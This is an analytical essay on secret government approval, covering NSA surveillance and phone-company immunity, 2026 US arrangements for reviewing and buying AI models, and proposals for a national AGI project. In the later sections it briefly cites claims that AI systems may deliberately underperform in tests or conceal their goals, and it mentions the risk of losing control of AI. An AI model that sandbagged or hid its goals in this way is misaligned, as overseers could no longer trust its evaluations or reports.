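A public statute already listed the documents that protect a phone company from lawsuits when it helps with surveillance. The company needs either a court order or a written certification from the attorney general or certain other officers. The certification must state that the law requires no warrant or court order, that the government has met all statutory requirements, and that it needs the specific assistance. The attorney general sent Companies A, B and C such a certification in January 2006, less than six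 weeks after the New York Times exposed part of the program. Hayden's earlier letters had asserted only that the program was a lawful use of the president's powers.

### The lawsuits and the immunity of 2008

By October 2007 customers and others had filed more than forty lawsuits against phone companies, seeking hundreds of billions of dollars in total. The best known was *Hepting v. AT&T Corp*, which came before Vaughn Walker, a federal judge in California. Customers accused AT&T of collaborating with the NSA to track the communications of millions of Americans without warrants (Walker 2006). The government joined the case and asked Walker to dismiss it to protect state secrets.

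Walker refused, and he also rejected AT&T's claim of immunity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*. He thought no reasonable company could have believed the dragnet the customers described was legal.

The Senate committee concluded almost the opposite, that the companies had acted in good faith, given the letters and the fear of further attacks. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Walker had to assume at that stage that the customers' allegations were true, while the senators had seen what officials told the companies. But the senators' study was also incomplete. They approved the bill 13 to 2 on 18 October 2007, nine days after the administration first let the committee read the presidential authorizations and the Justice Department's opinions. They wrote that the immunity provision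 "makes no assessment about the legality of the President's program".

In 2008 Congress enacted a version of this immunity. A court must dismiss a lawsuit against a company if the attorney general certifies one of five things:

- the company acted under an order of the surveillance court;
- it had a certification that an existing statute provides for;
- it had a directive under the newer surveillance laws;
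- it helped with a counterterrorism program that the president authorized between September 2001 and January 2007, after receiving a written request indicating that the president had authorized the activity and that somebody had determined it to be lawful;
- it did not help at all.

The judge can reject the certification if it lacks substantial evidence, a somewhat stricter check than the Senate committee had proposed. But if the attorney general declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge must review the evidence in private and can't reveal which of the five grounds applied, so a company that gave the NSA everything it wanted could receive the same ruling as one that refused.

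Under the fourth ground, a company's protection depends on what officials wrote to it, not on whether they were right. Congress also did not require that the attorney general be the one to determine that the program was lawful, so the letters citing Gonzales counted even without the Justice Department's support.

Attorney General Michael Mukasey certified that every company in the lawsuits fell under at least one of the grounds, and Walker dismissed the cases in 2009. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the immunity in *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011). It rejected the customers' argument that Congress had let the attorney general change the law case by case, reasoning that he was only applying the law, as officials do when they grant a witness immunity. The judges also stressed that customers could still sue the government, whose officials were the "primary players" in the alleged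 wiretapping.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, the judges revived one such lawsuit on the same day. Walker had dismissed it because the customers had not shown that the surveillance affected them personally. The case ended in 2022, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, without a ruling on whether the surveillance had been lawful. The judges could not have known this in 2011, but the outcome weakens their main reassurance to AT&T's customers.

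### Spies who sued for their pay

An early case on secret dealings with the government began in July 1861, when Abraham Lincoln hired William Lloyd to spy behind Confederate lines for $200 a month. Lloyd served throughout the war, but the government paid only his expenses. After he died, the administrator of his estate, Enoch Totten, sued for the unpaid salary.

The lower court's judges split evenly over whether Lincoln had the power to make such a contract. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court held that he did, because a commander in chief may employ secret agents in wartime. But it also held that Totten could not sue, because Lloyd and Lincoln must both have understood that neither would ever reveal the arrangement, so bringing the lawsuit broke the contract.

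The Court confirmed this rule in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005). A husband and wife from a Soviet-bloc country said the CIA had persuaded them to spy by promising to support them for life. They later settled in the United States, and when the husband lost his job at a bank, the CIA refused to resume its payments. The couple argued that they were claiming fair treatment under the Constitution, not just suing on a contract. The justices unanimously ruled against them because any claim that depended on proving a secret spying relationship would expose it.

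Under these cases, even if the president has the right to hire a company in secret, the company may be unable to go to court if officials promise to pay its legal costs and then change their minds. Lloyd's estate lost even though the Supreme Court accepted that Lincoln had the power to hire him.

The government tried to extend the rule to the phone companies' customers. It argued that nobody could confirm or deny whether MCI and Verizon had worked with the NSA, so the lawsuits could not proceed. Lawyers for the customers, including EFF, a digital-rights group, replied that *Totten* did not cover their case. Walker agreed in *Hepting*, since AT&T's customers had never promised the government to keep anything secret. This seems right, because people who sign up for a telephone line do not accept the risks of secrecy the way Lloyd did when he took the job.

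### The White House burglars

A criminal defendant may argue that an official's approval makes him blameless. The leading example began in 1971, after Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The White House set up a unit to investigate leaks. Howard Hunt, a former CIA officer in the unit, recruited Bernard Barker and Eugenio Martinez to break into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, Lewis Fielding. Barker had worked for Hunt during preparations for the Bay of Pigs invasion.

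Both men said they had believed that Hunt had the authority to send them. The trial judge, Gerhard Gesell, told the jury that a mistake about the legality of the break-in was no defense, as *United States v. Bernard L. Barker* recounts.

In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Barker* (1976), two of three judges voted to reverse the convictions and order a new trial, but for different reasons. Malcolm Wilkey thought the men had a defense if they reasonably relied on Hunt's apparent authority and there was a plausible legal theory under which he could have had it. Robert Merhige relied on a narrower principle that protects people who reasonably follow an official's statement of what the law allows. Harold Leventhal dissented because he thought the usual rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse should still apply to burglars working for the White House.

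The court was much less forgiving to John Ehrlichman, the Nixon adviser who had approved a covert operation to examine Fielding's files on condition that nobody could trace it. Wilkey also wrote the opinion in the companion case, *United States of America v. John D. Ehrlichman*, which upheld the conviction. Ehrlichman argued that national security justified the search, but Wilkey replied that such an exception would at least require specific approval from the president or the attorney general, and Ehrlichman had neither. Ehrlichman also could not plead, as Barker could, that he had trusted the White House, because he was one of the people who gave Barker a reason to trust it.

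Lawyers still disagree about how broadly *Barker* applies. Emmerich (2025) notes in *The President Told Me To* that the judges split on whether the official must have had actual power to authorize the act. The question came up again when several people charged over the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol said they had only done what President Trump told them to do. If apparent authority is enough, a president's word could excuse a great deal, so courts have good reason to require that the defendant's belief in that authority was reasonable.

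A related defense, entrapment by estoppel, covers people whom an official has wrongly told that something is legal. According to a table of cases by the law firm Holland & Knight, a defendant must show that an official who had the power to give such advice and knew all the relevant facts told her the conduct was permissible. She must also show that she reasonably relied on that advice.

If a prosecutor had charged the phone companies, they could have met most of these conditions by producing their letters. The condition about knowing the facts would have been harder to meet, because Yoo's opinions had not covered everything the NSA was doing.

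### Excuse and authority

Suppose a police officer asks a locksmith to open an apartment and falsely tells her that a judge has signed a warrant. The locksmith has done nothing blameworthy by opening it, and no sensible prosecutor would charge her. The legislature might even stop the tenant from suing her, so that other locksmiths will keep helping the police. Her honest belief in the warrant is an excuse, which she wouldn't have needed if the warrant had been real. But the police still entered the apartment without authority, and the tenant can still object to that.

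An official's secret assurance may excuse a company from blame, as Barker hoped one would excuse him. It may also meet the conditions of a law that protects the company from lawsuits, and it may be good evidence that the company's managers were honest. None of this shows that the public authorized what the company did.

Congress passed the 2008 immunity for the companies openly, after the program became known. This was a democratic decision, but it was about who should bear the cost of the lawsuits. The Senate committee took no position on whether the program was legal and deliberately left the suits against the government alone. Its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, voted for the immunity, but he wrote in the committee's report that Bush had undermined the program's "legitimacy and effectiveness" by avoiding the surveillance court and telling only a handful of members of Congress.

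The immunity doesn't prove that the companies broke the law, either. A company with a valid court order was already immune under the older statute, but it couldn't show the order to a judge because the government claimed that even the company's involvement was a state secret. A company that had refused to help had the same trouble proving its innocence.

### Could the companies have checked?

In May 2006 USA Today reported that phone companies had been giving the NSA records of tens of millions of customers' calls. Verizon and BellSouth denied handing over calling data. AT&T responded that it had an obligation to assist government agencies, according to Michigan Public's *Phone Companies Distance Themselves from NSA* (2006). That claim is hard to reconcile with the inspector general's account, in which the NSA told companies they were free to refuse.

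A better defense is that a company can't check the government's legal claims. A phone company's lawyer knew even less than the NSA's lawyers, who could not read Yoo's opinions, and she could not judge how serious the terrorist threat was. She had a letter stating that the country's chief law enforcement officer had approved the program. If companies refused whenever they had private doubts about the law, unelected executives could veto urgent government work.

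Qwest, another phone company, is the best test of this defense because it refused. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, learned that the NSA lacked the legal authority he had asked about and did not want to use any legal process. He concluded that handing over customers' records would violate a telecommunications privacy law, according to a statement by his lawyer reported by CBS News. Qwest's lawyers asked the NSA to take its request to the surveillance court. A source told USA Today that the NSA declined because the court "might not agree with them", according to The Salt Lake Tribune. The source also said that the NSA refused to get a letter from the attorney general's office for similar reasons, according to a copy of the USA Today article posted on Daily Kos.

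This evidence has weaknesses. The sources were anonymous, and Nacchio's lawyer was speaking for a client who faced criminal charges over his conduct at Qwest. Nacchio later claimed that the NSA first approached him in February 2001, months before the attacks that supposedly made the program necessary. But he made this claim in his own criminal case, where the judge ruled the issue irrelevant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*. The NSA also did not always refuse to involve the attorney general. When Company C asked for his written opinion in June 2003, he sent a letter that August saying the request was lawful and directing the company to comply.

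Still, if the account of Qwest's refusal is roughly right, the company asked for a kind of document that ordinary surveillance law provides for, and refused when it couldn't get one. Its lawyers didn't need to read Yoo's opinions or form a view about the president's wartime powers. The Senate committee acknowledged that companies have an "unparalleled ability" to insist on the proper papers, because the government can't reach their customers' communications without their help. It called the immunity a one-time response, so that companies would keep asking for those papers. Executives may not believe this, since Congress protected them the first time.

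Other companies had doubts too. Company F asked for a letter from the attorney general in October 2002 and, according to the NSA's general counsel, stayed out because it feared being sued. Company E's chief executive agreed to help, but its general counsel later decided against it. When Company G's lawyer wanted to consult an outside law firm in 2003, the NSA dropped its request because it did not want to tell anyone else about the program. A company could therefore question the request and refuse it, but might not be able to get independent advice before agreeing.

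The excuse that companies couldn't check is fairly convincing for October 2001, when officials expected another attack within days. It becomes less convincing with each renewal, since Companies A and B each received 44 letters over five years. They should have questioned the March 2004 letter, because a different lawyer was vouching for the program. The acting attorney general could have signed while Attorney General Ashcroft was in the hospital, so Ashcroft's absence didn't explain the change, though an executive might have assumed it did.

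Qwest's refusal did little to limit the program. Fox News' *Ex-Qwest CEO Balked at NSA's Request for Records* reports that the NSA kept asking until Nacchio left in June 2002, and that his successor ended the talks only in 2004. Meanwhile, the NSA was getting call records from other companies. Qwest could protect its own customers, but it didn't disclose the NSA's request publicly, and customers learned of it only when USA Today published its report.

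## Undisclosed government arrangements with AI companies in 2026

Like the phone companies after 2001, AI companies now have to decide how to answer government requests whose terms outsiders can't read. Officials ask to examine the most capable new AI models before release, and the military uses commercial models on classified networks. These arrangements are for reviewing or buying AI systems, and there is no public evidence that a president has secretly approved a world-altering project by a private company.

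### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced a model called Mythos that had advanced hacking abilities. It let selected partners use Mythos first so they could strengthen their defenses, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that President Trump called off the first signing of an order on such models because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

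The order itself is public, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified method for measuring a model's cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it. The order also gave officials 60 days to create a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose.

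The order states that it does not create a mandatory license, and it invokes no statute that would authorize one. Just Security argues that a compulsory system would need such a statute, and that courts would quickly block a permit system without one. But a president hardly needs a statute to request a company's cooperation, so the framework's legality depends largely on whether companies can really refuse.

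The security case for early access is reasonable. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this access gives agencies time to test how a model could attack or defend computer networks before the public can use it. But developers of dangerous models could avoid review by declining to take part, and hackers could target federal systems that hold sensitive details about models.

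### A framework the public can't read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details. The next day officials briefed a handful of invited companies and said the administration would not publish it, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor. The officials also said they would host a public event later that month to promote it.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had already read a draft of the rules for reviewing their own products and sent in edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). Senators were still asking what the rules contained. An official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies.

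Reports disagree about whether the framework is classified. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, writes that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relays what three sources told Axios, reports that both are. If Constantin is right, classification doesn't prevent officials from releasing the framework, and they are withholding it by choice.

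According to Axios's sources, the reviews cover only closed models, which developers keep on their own systems, and exempt open-source ones. The sources also said that models under review stay in secure environments and that the company's employees have limited use of them for the 30 days. If the open-source exemption is real, it needs an explanation. An open-source model with the same hacking skills would be harder to control, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

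Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". Voters can't tell from his statement whether officials found anything dangerous or asked for any changes.

The White House has not publicly explained the secrecy, and it did not answer Semafor's questions about its reasons or later questions from CBS News. A defender could argue that a company that knew the tests could train its model to pass them, and that a foreign government could learn which abilities American officials were unable to detect. These are good reasons to classify the tests, but they don't explain why the public can't know which companies may take part, who chooses the trusted partners, or what happens if a company disagrees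 with the NSA. The order's promise to protect companies' confidential information covers facts about a model, not the rules for reviewing it.

The administration had still not published the framework by 13 October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. There is no sign that the administration has released it since.

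### Whether companies can refuse

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had to suspend access for every foreign national, even those in the United States. The public also lost access to the models.

Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Altman called the restriction "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

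The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". The center is a liberal think tank, but critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute complained to Semafor about a "de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June.

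Both episodes happened before officials finished the framework, so they are weak evidence of how it works in practice. OpenAI may also have shared the government's concerns about GPT-5.6, and the center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a company that has just watched a competitor lose its main product will probably find it hard to refuse a request from the same government. Qwest could refuse the NSA and keep selling telephone service, but an AI company that refuses a review might reasonably expect export controls.

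The center also describes how a president could abuse the system. He could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while a competitor in which his family had invested released its model. Nobody has shown that abuses like these have happened, but without published criteria for choosing partners, even an honest administration could not easily prove that they haven't.

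### The letters asking for publication

On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials. They asked to receive, within 30 days, an unclassified account of the policy on limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. This would separate the policy's rules from any classified details, much as second-order publicity requires.

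The senators complained of a "black-box" process. They thought that customers who feared losing access to American models overnight would switch to Chinese ones. As evidence, they noted that one Chinese AI company's share price had nearly doubled while Anthropic was under export controls, though share prices rise for many reasons. CyberScoop also quoted their constitutional argument that the executive must keep Congress "fully apprised" when it uses power Congress has delegated, as with export controls. They wanted Congress to replace the framework with a public statute.

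Gillibrand sits on the Senate's intelligence and armed services committees, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). If she had to ask in an open letter what the policy was, the administration had probably told even its overseers rather little. (The letter was also a way for the opposition to put pressure on the president, so it may somewhat understate what she knew.)

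Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that in September more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they argued that because the government gains the power to deny the public access to a very important technology, it owes the public an account of how the reviews work. They also argued that if only the largest companies know the rules, smaller and open-source developers are at a disadvantage, and the big companies may come to influence the officials who are supposed to check them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, also noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

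These arguments require different remedies. The White House could answer the complaint about competition by showing the framework to every developer in confidence, but voters would still know nothing about it. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which also asked for publication, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Only publication would answer his objection, which is closer to the one against secret law.

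*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 6 October two more Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the framework. The companies' edits in July make this a fair question. Companies often comment on draft regulations, but normally other people can read the draft and comment too.

A month later Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry. From January they will be able to subpoena the framework or write a law to replace it. The roundup also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. These voters could punish the administration for hiding the framework,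 but they couldn't judge whether it was any good.

### The testing center and the White House

A small Commerce Department center tests AI models and used to publish some of its findings. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing assessments while they implemented the executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI and other companies had talked to the administration about preserving the center's role.

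In October, The Information reported that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former government officials who said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still had no permanent director and was not publishing its research.

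The two sources were anonymous, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. Some people think the change could bring the center more money and attention, since it would work closer to the president. The center has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Critics fear officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

The center was a civilian body that could publish results for other researchers to compare with their own, though it was never independent of the president, because the Commerce Department works for him too. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards, so buyers don't have to trust the manufacturer or the president. If the center's staff now answer to the office that decides which models to hold back,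 and publish nothing, outside readers can't tell whether a decision followed from the tests.

### The accord of 29 September

The administration did publish a second arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. News agencies reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

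Anyone can read what the companies promised in the September accord and complain if they break their word, but complaints may be the only consequence. The accord is still better for democratic accountability than the framework, because hardly anyone can check whether officials are following the framework. The framework is probably more important, though, because it may have real force. The government behind it has already forced one company to withdraw its models.

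### AI on classified military networks

The military's arrangements with AI companies were public at first. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". Early in 2026 the department wanted to expand these agreements and use the models on classified networks.

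Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to drop both restrictions by 5:01 p.m. that Friday. Seventy-four minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that could keep other government contractors from using its products. The two sides have been fighting over this in court.

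A few hours later Altman announced that OpenAI had its own agreement, and said it included the two restrictions that the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. Understanding AI examined the wording OpenAI published and doubted that it restricted much. The agreement bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but defines that phrase using existing laws and directives, all of which were in force when the NSA was secretly collecting the country's phone records.

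A contract that requires the military to obey the law may allow whatever the military's own lawyers think the law allows. Katrina Mulligan, who handled national security partnerships at OpenAI, was asked whether the Pentagon might use the company's models to analyze commercial data in bulk. She said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. But the Defense Intelligence Agency had already bought Americans' smartphone location data without a warrant, because it interpreted a Supreme Court decision on such data as not covering purchases.

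OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. It plans to train its models to refuse improper requests and to have engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. This makes it important to know how often the Pentagon expects the models to refuse.

The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) reports that all four companies agreed to exchange information with the military as well as sell it software. One document, P00003, includes a request for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates".

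OpenAI and the Pentagon say that this was a draft and that they removed the phrase before signing. They may be right, but *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports evidence that casts doubt on their account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received were labelled as drafts. OpenAI and the government both signed a paper on 6 February agreeing to an expanded version of P00003, though this doesn't settle which text they meant. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The public has little chance of knowing which version was binding if the government's own lawyer needed more time to work it out.

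Even less is known about Google. Its 2025 prototype contract is among the released records, but in September The Intercept was still waiting for documents on classified networks from every company except OpenAI. Outsiders therefore can't compare Google's terms with the ones Anthropic refused to give up.

The Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic deserves some sympathy. Elected officials and their appointees should decide how the military uses what it buys, and a company's executives have no mandate from voters. But this is mostly an argument for Congress to write the limits into public law, as Understanding AI recommends, and a poor one for settling them in a contract that neither voters nor most legislators can read.

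Anthropic's refusal, unlike Qwest's, at least made public what was in dispute. Within days of Hegseth's ultimatum, anyone following the news knew which two restrictions the Pentagon would not accept from Anthropic, and Congress could have legislated on either.

### Shallow secrets with deeper parts

The review framework is a shallow secret because people know that it exists, who ordered it and roughly what it is for. That knowledge is why senators and campaign groups could demand its release. The military contracts are also shallow secrets, and a newspaper could sue for them because it knew what to ask for.

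Particular decisions made under these arrangements may be much deeper secrets than the arrangements themselves. Since neither side has to disclose that a review took place, officials could ask a company to change or delay a model without outsiders suspecting it. The military could also use a model in ways that nobody who read about the contracts would have imagined. Citizens expect the armed forces to keep their operations secret, but few would expect those operations to include analyzing Americans' location data with the model behind a commercial chatbot.

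A deep secret would leave no public evidence, so the lack of evidence for a secretly approved AI project can't prove that none exists. But without such evidence, nobody should treat the known arrangements as an example of one. The order of 2 June concerns cyber capabilities, so a company whose model passes the review learns, at most, that officials saw no cyber-related reason to hold it back.

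## Whether secret approval could legitimate a private AI project

The publicly known arrangements in 2026 let officials review or buy AI systems. Several authors have proposed or predicted something much larger, a national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI would match or beat people at all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far surpass them. Companies would probably do much of the work on such a project.

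### What the proposals say about oversight

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made one such proposal in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve members approved. The report recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The executive branch would get broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI and data center companies, and the project's supplies would get the highest priority rating for defense orders.

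Unlike the Manhattan Project it is named after, this program would begin with a public vote. But the recommendation doesn't mention oversight after that. Elsewhere on the same list, the commission did propose oversight, asking that the Commerce Department be required to tell congressional committees within 30 days when it licenses exports to companies under special trade restrictions. Without a similar reporting duty, a program with broad contracts could start openly and officials could then make its biggest decisions in secret.

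In *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, former AI company researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to join more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), perhaps through a joint venture like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. He calls his main claim descriptive, though he also argues that company chief executives shouldn't have this much power. In a footnote, he recalls that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project. He advises against repeating that secrecy and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

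The public would learn through Senate confirmation who runs the project, but a senator who confirms a director hasn't approved what the director does later. Aschenbrenner also suggests the Quebec agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill as a possible model for cooperation with allies. In 1946, Congress broke the wartime promises to Britain because most members had never heard of them.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) proposes controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. But an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, so the chain of command is much better at stopping a general or a contractor from acting alone than at stopping a president.

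Two former government officials, Chessen and Martell (2025), oppose secrecy more directly. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, they argue that democracy depends on spreading power out, and that secret, centralized development would concentrate it. They prefer the public, civilian Apollo program as a model. By their figures, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each used about 0.4 percent of the country's annual output, so Apollo's openness didn't prevent a huge effort. They also worry that a secret project would make people distrust AI. That concern is about perceived legitimacy, which a government might gain through good publicity while keeping all the power.

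Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, questions whether a national project would be representative. If only Americans controlled it, it would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population, and he thinks even American voters might not keep control. He would rather leave AGI to companies that sell shares worldwide and follow government rules, so that the company and the government could each block the other. But shareholders' influence depends on their wealth, and Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence. The two vetoes also don't help when a president and a company want the same thing, because neither has a reason to block it.

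Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it would provoke America's rivals. They expect that satellites would spot its data centers and that China would sabotage the project rather than accept American dominance or the risk that the Americans lose control of their system. If they are right, a secret project would expose the public to a risk of attack, and China's leaders would understand that risk better than American voters would.

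*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for oversight. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but asks how to make it safer if it does. Under her plan, Congress would give a board of technical experts binding power over decisions such as training a larger model. She does not cover the concentration of power, though she thinks it deserves serious consideration.

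### The argument in five premises

A company working on a secretly approved project could argue that it acts with the voters' authority because:

1. The president acts for the voters.
2. The president's office covers a decision of this kind.
3. Secrecy does not void the decision.
4. The president's authority can pass to a company.
5. The company stays within that authority.

The argument needs all five premises, so strong evidence for one can't make up for the failure of another. The first premise relies on the president's electoral mandate. The second involves both the law and what voters could reasonably have expected the office to include.

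The fourth premise is usually the easiest to defend. Governments hire companies to build bridges and warships, and few people think this makes the projects illegitimate. But a company can't receive more authority than the president had, and there may be acts a government shouldn't delegate. Situational Awareness notes that private companies help make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished weapon.

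### One request and three kinds of approval

Suppose an American company has an AI system that can break into almost any computer network. The company believes a state laboratory abroad is weeks away from building an AI system the laboratory won't be able to control. It asks permission to use its own system to permanently destroy the foreign one, along with the research behind it and every backup. The laboratory's data centers also hold hospital records, which the company says its system will leave alone. If the attack succeeds, the company will have no serious competitor.

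In the first version of the case, the president's national security adviser tells the company's chief executive over dinner that the president wants it to go ahead. In the second, the president signs a finding and reports it to the Gang of Eight before the attack.

In the third version, Congress has already passed a statute after a public debate. The statute lets the president order the destruction of a foreign AI system that threatens mass deaths, if nothing less drastic would work, and lets her hire a company to do it. Only the target, timing and methods stay secret.

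| Premise | Adviser's assurance | Finding | Public statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president acts for the voters | Unproven, since she may not have decided anything | Holds | Holds |
| Her office covers the decision | Fails, because an adviser can't make a finding | Probably holds in law, doubtful as a mandate | Holds if she meets the statute's conditions |
| Secrecy does not void it | Fails | Doubtful | Holds |
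| Authority can pass to the company | Fails, since there is none to pass | Holds for what the finding covers | Holds |
| The company stays within it | Nobody can tell | Depends on what the company does | Depends on what the company does |

In the first version, the adviser may have misunderstood the president, or may be deciding for her, as Poindexter did for Reagan. The chief executive's honest belief in the assurance could excuse him, but it wouldn't give him authority. Nobody has written down any limits either, so if the system also wipes the hospital records, the company can claim that the approval covered that.

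The finding is clearly the president's decision, and the covert-action statute gives her considerable legal power to make it. (A lawyer might object that wrecking another state's most important laboratory could start a war, and that the decision to go to war belongs to Congress.) It is less clear that voters gave her this power. Few people who followed the public debate about covert action would have expected a finding to leave one American company in control of the world's most powerful technology.

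The Gang of Eight can't veto the attack, and they can't use their power over next year's budget to stop something that lasts an hour. They may not even learn from the presidential finding which company stands to gain.

Under the public statute, Americans have had a chance to debate this kind of attack and to vote against members of Congress who supported it. But if the company copied the laboratory's research before deleting it, it would still be taking something valuable without permission, much as Secord kept the surplus from the missile sales.

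### Approval based on facts that only the company understands

In all three versions, the president may rely on the company for nearly everything she knows about the attack. The company told the government that the laboratory was weeks from disaster and that the hospital records would be safe. In 1942, by contrast, Roosevelt learned about the bomb from Vannevar Bush, who worked for him, and the government had to tell DuPont what its plant was for.

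A patient's consent to surgery depends on what the surgeon told her. If he hid that the operation often fails, or that he owns the company that makes the implant, she can fairly say she never agreed to what he did. Similarly, a company that misleads the president about an attack can't rely on her signature. If the company made an honest mistake, it is less to blame, but the president still didn't understand what she was approving.

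The company may not know the facts either. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that AI systems may deliberately underperform in tests or conceal their goals, and that nobody can yet make a complete case for the safety of systems much more advanced than those of 2025. Presidents often decide under uncertainty, so this doesn't make approval impossible, but the president needs to know how uncertain the company is. If the system left the hospitals alone in forty tests on a smaller network, the company should tell the president that, rather than say that the system will leave them alone.

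Hendrycks and colleagues fear that competition between countries could push officials to accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI. By contrast, they note, the physicist Arthur Compton thought the first atomic bomb should not be tested if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. Voters might accept a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe if the alternative were bad enough, but it is hard to believe that they accepted it just by electing a president.

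### When the company drafts its own permission

Government lawyers who don't understand an AI system will probably ask its maker what the permission should cover. Officials have already let AI companies edit the draft review framework. In the hypothetical case, the company might suggest wording that lets it take "all technically necessary steps" to disable the foreign system. If the president signed this, the company would decide which steps are necessary and could hardly exceed its authority. The fifth premise would then be true, but it wouldn't help show that the project is legitimate.

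Contractors often help write their own terms, which can be sensible because they may know the work better than the client does. The company's draft does little harm if someone in the government understands it well enough to narrow it. One way to check is to ask an official what the permission forbids, without letting her consult the company. She should be able to answer that the company may not copy the research, enter networks outside the laboratory or keep its access afterwards. If the draft doesn't mention copying, she should ask why, since the company would profit from copying the research.

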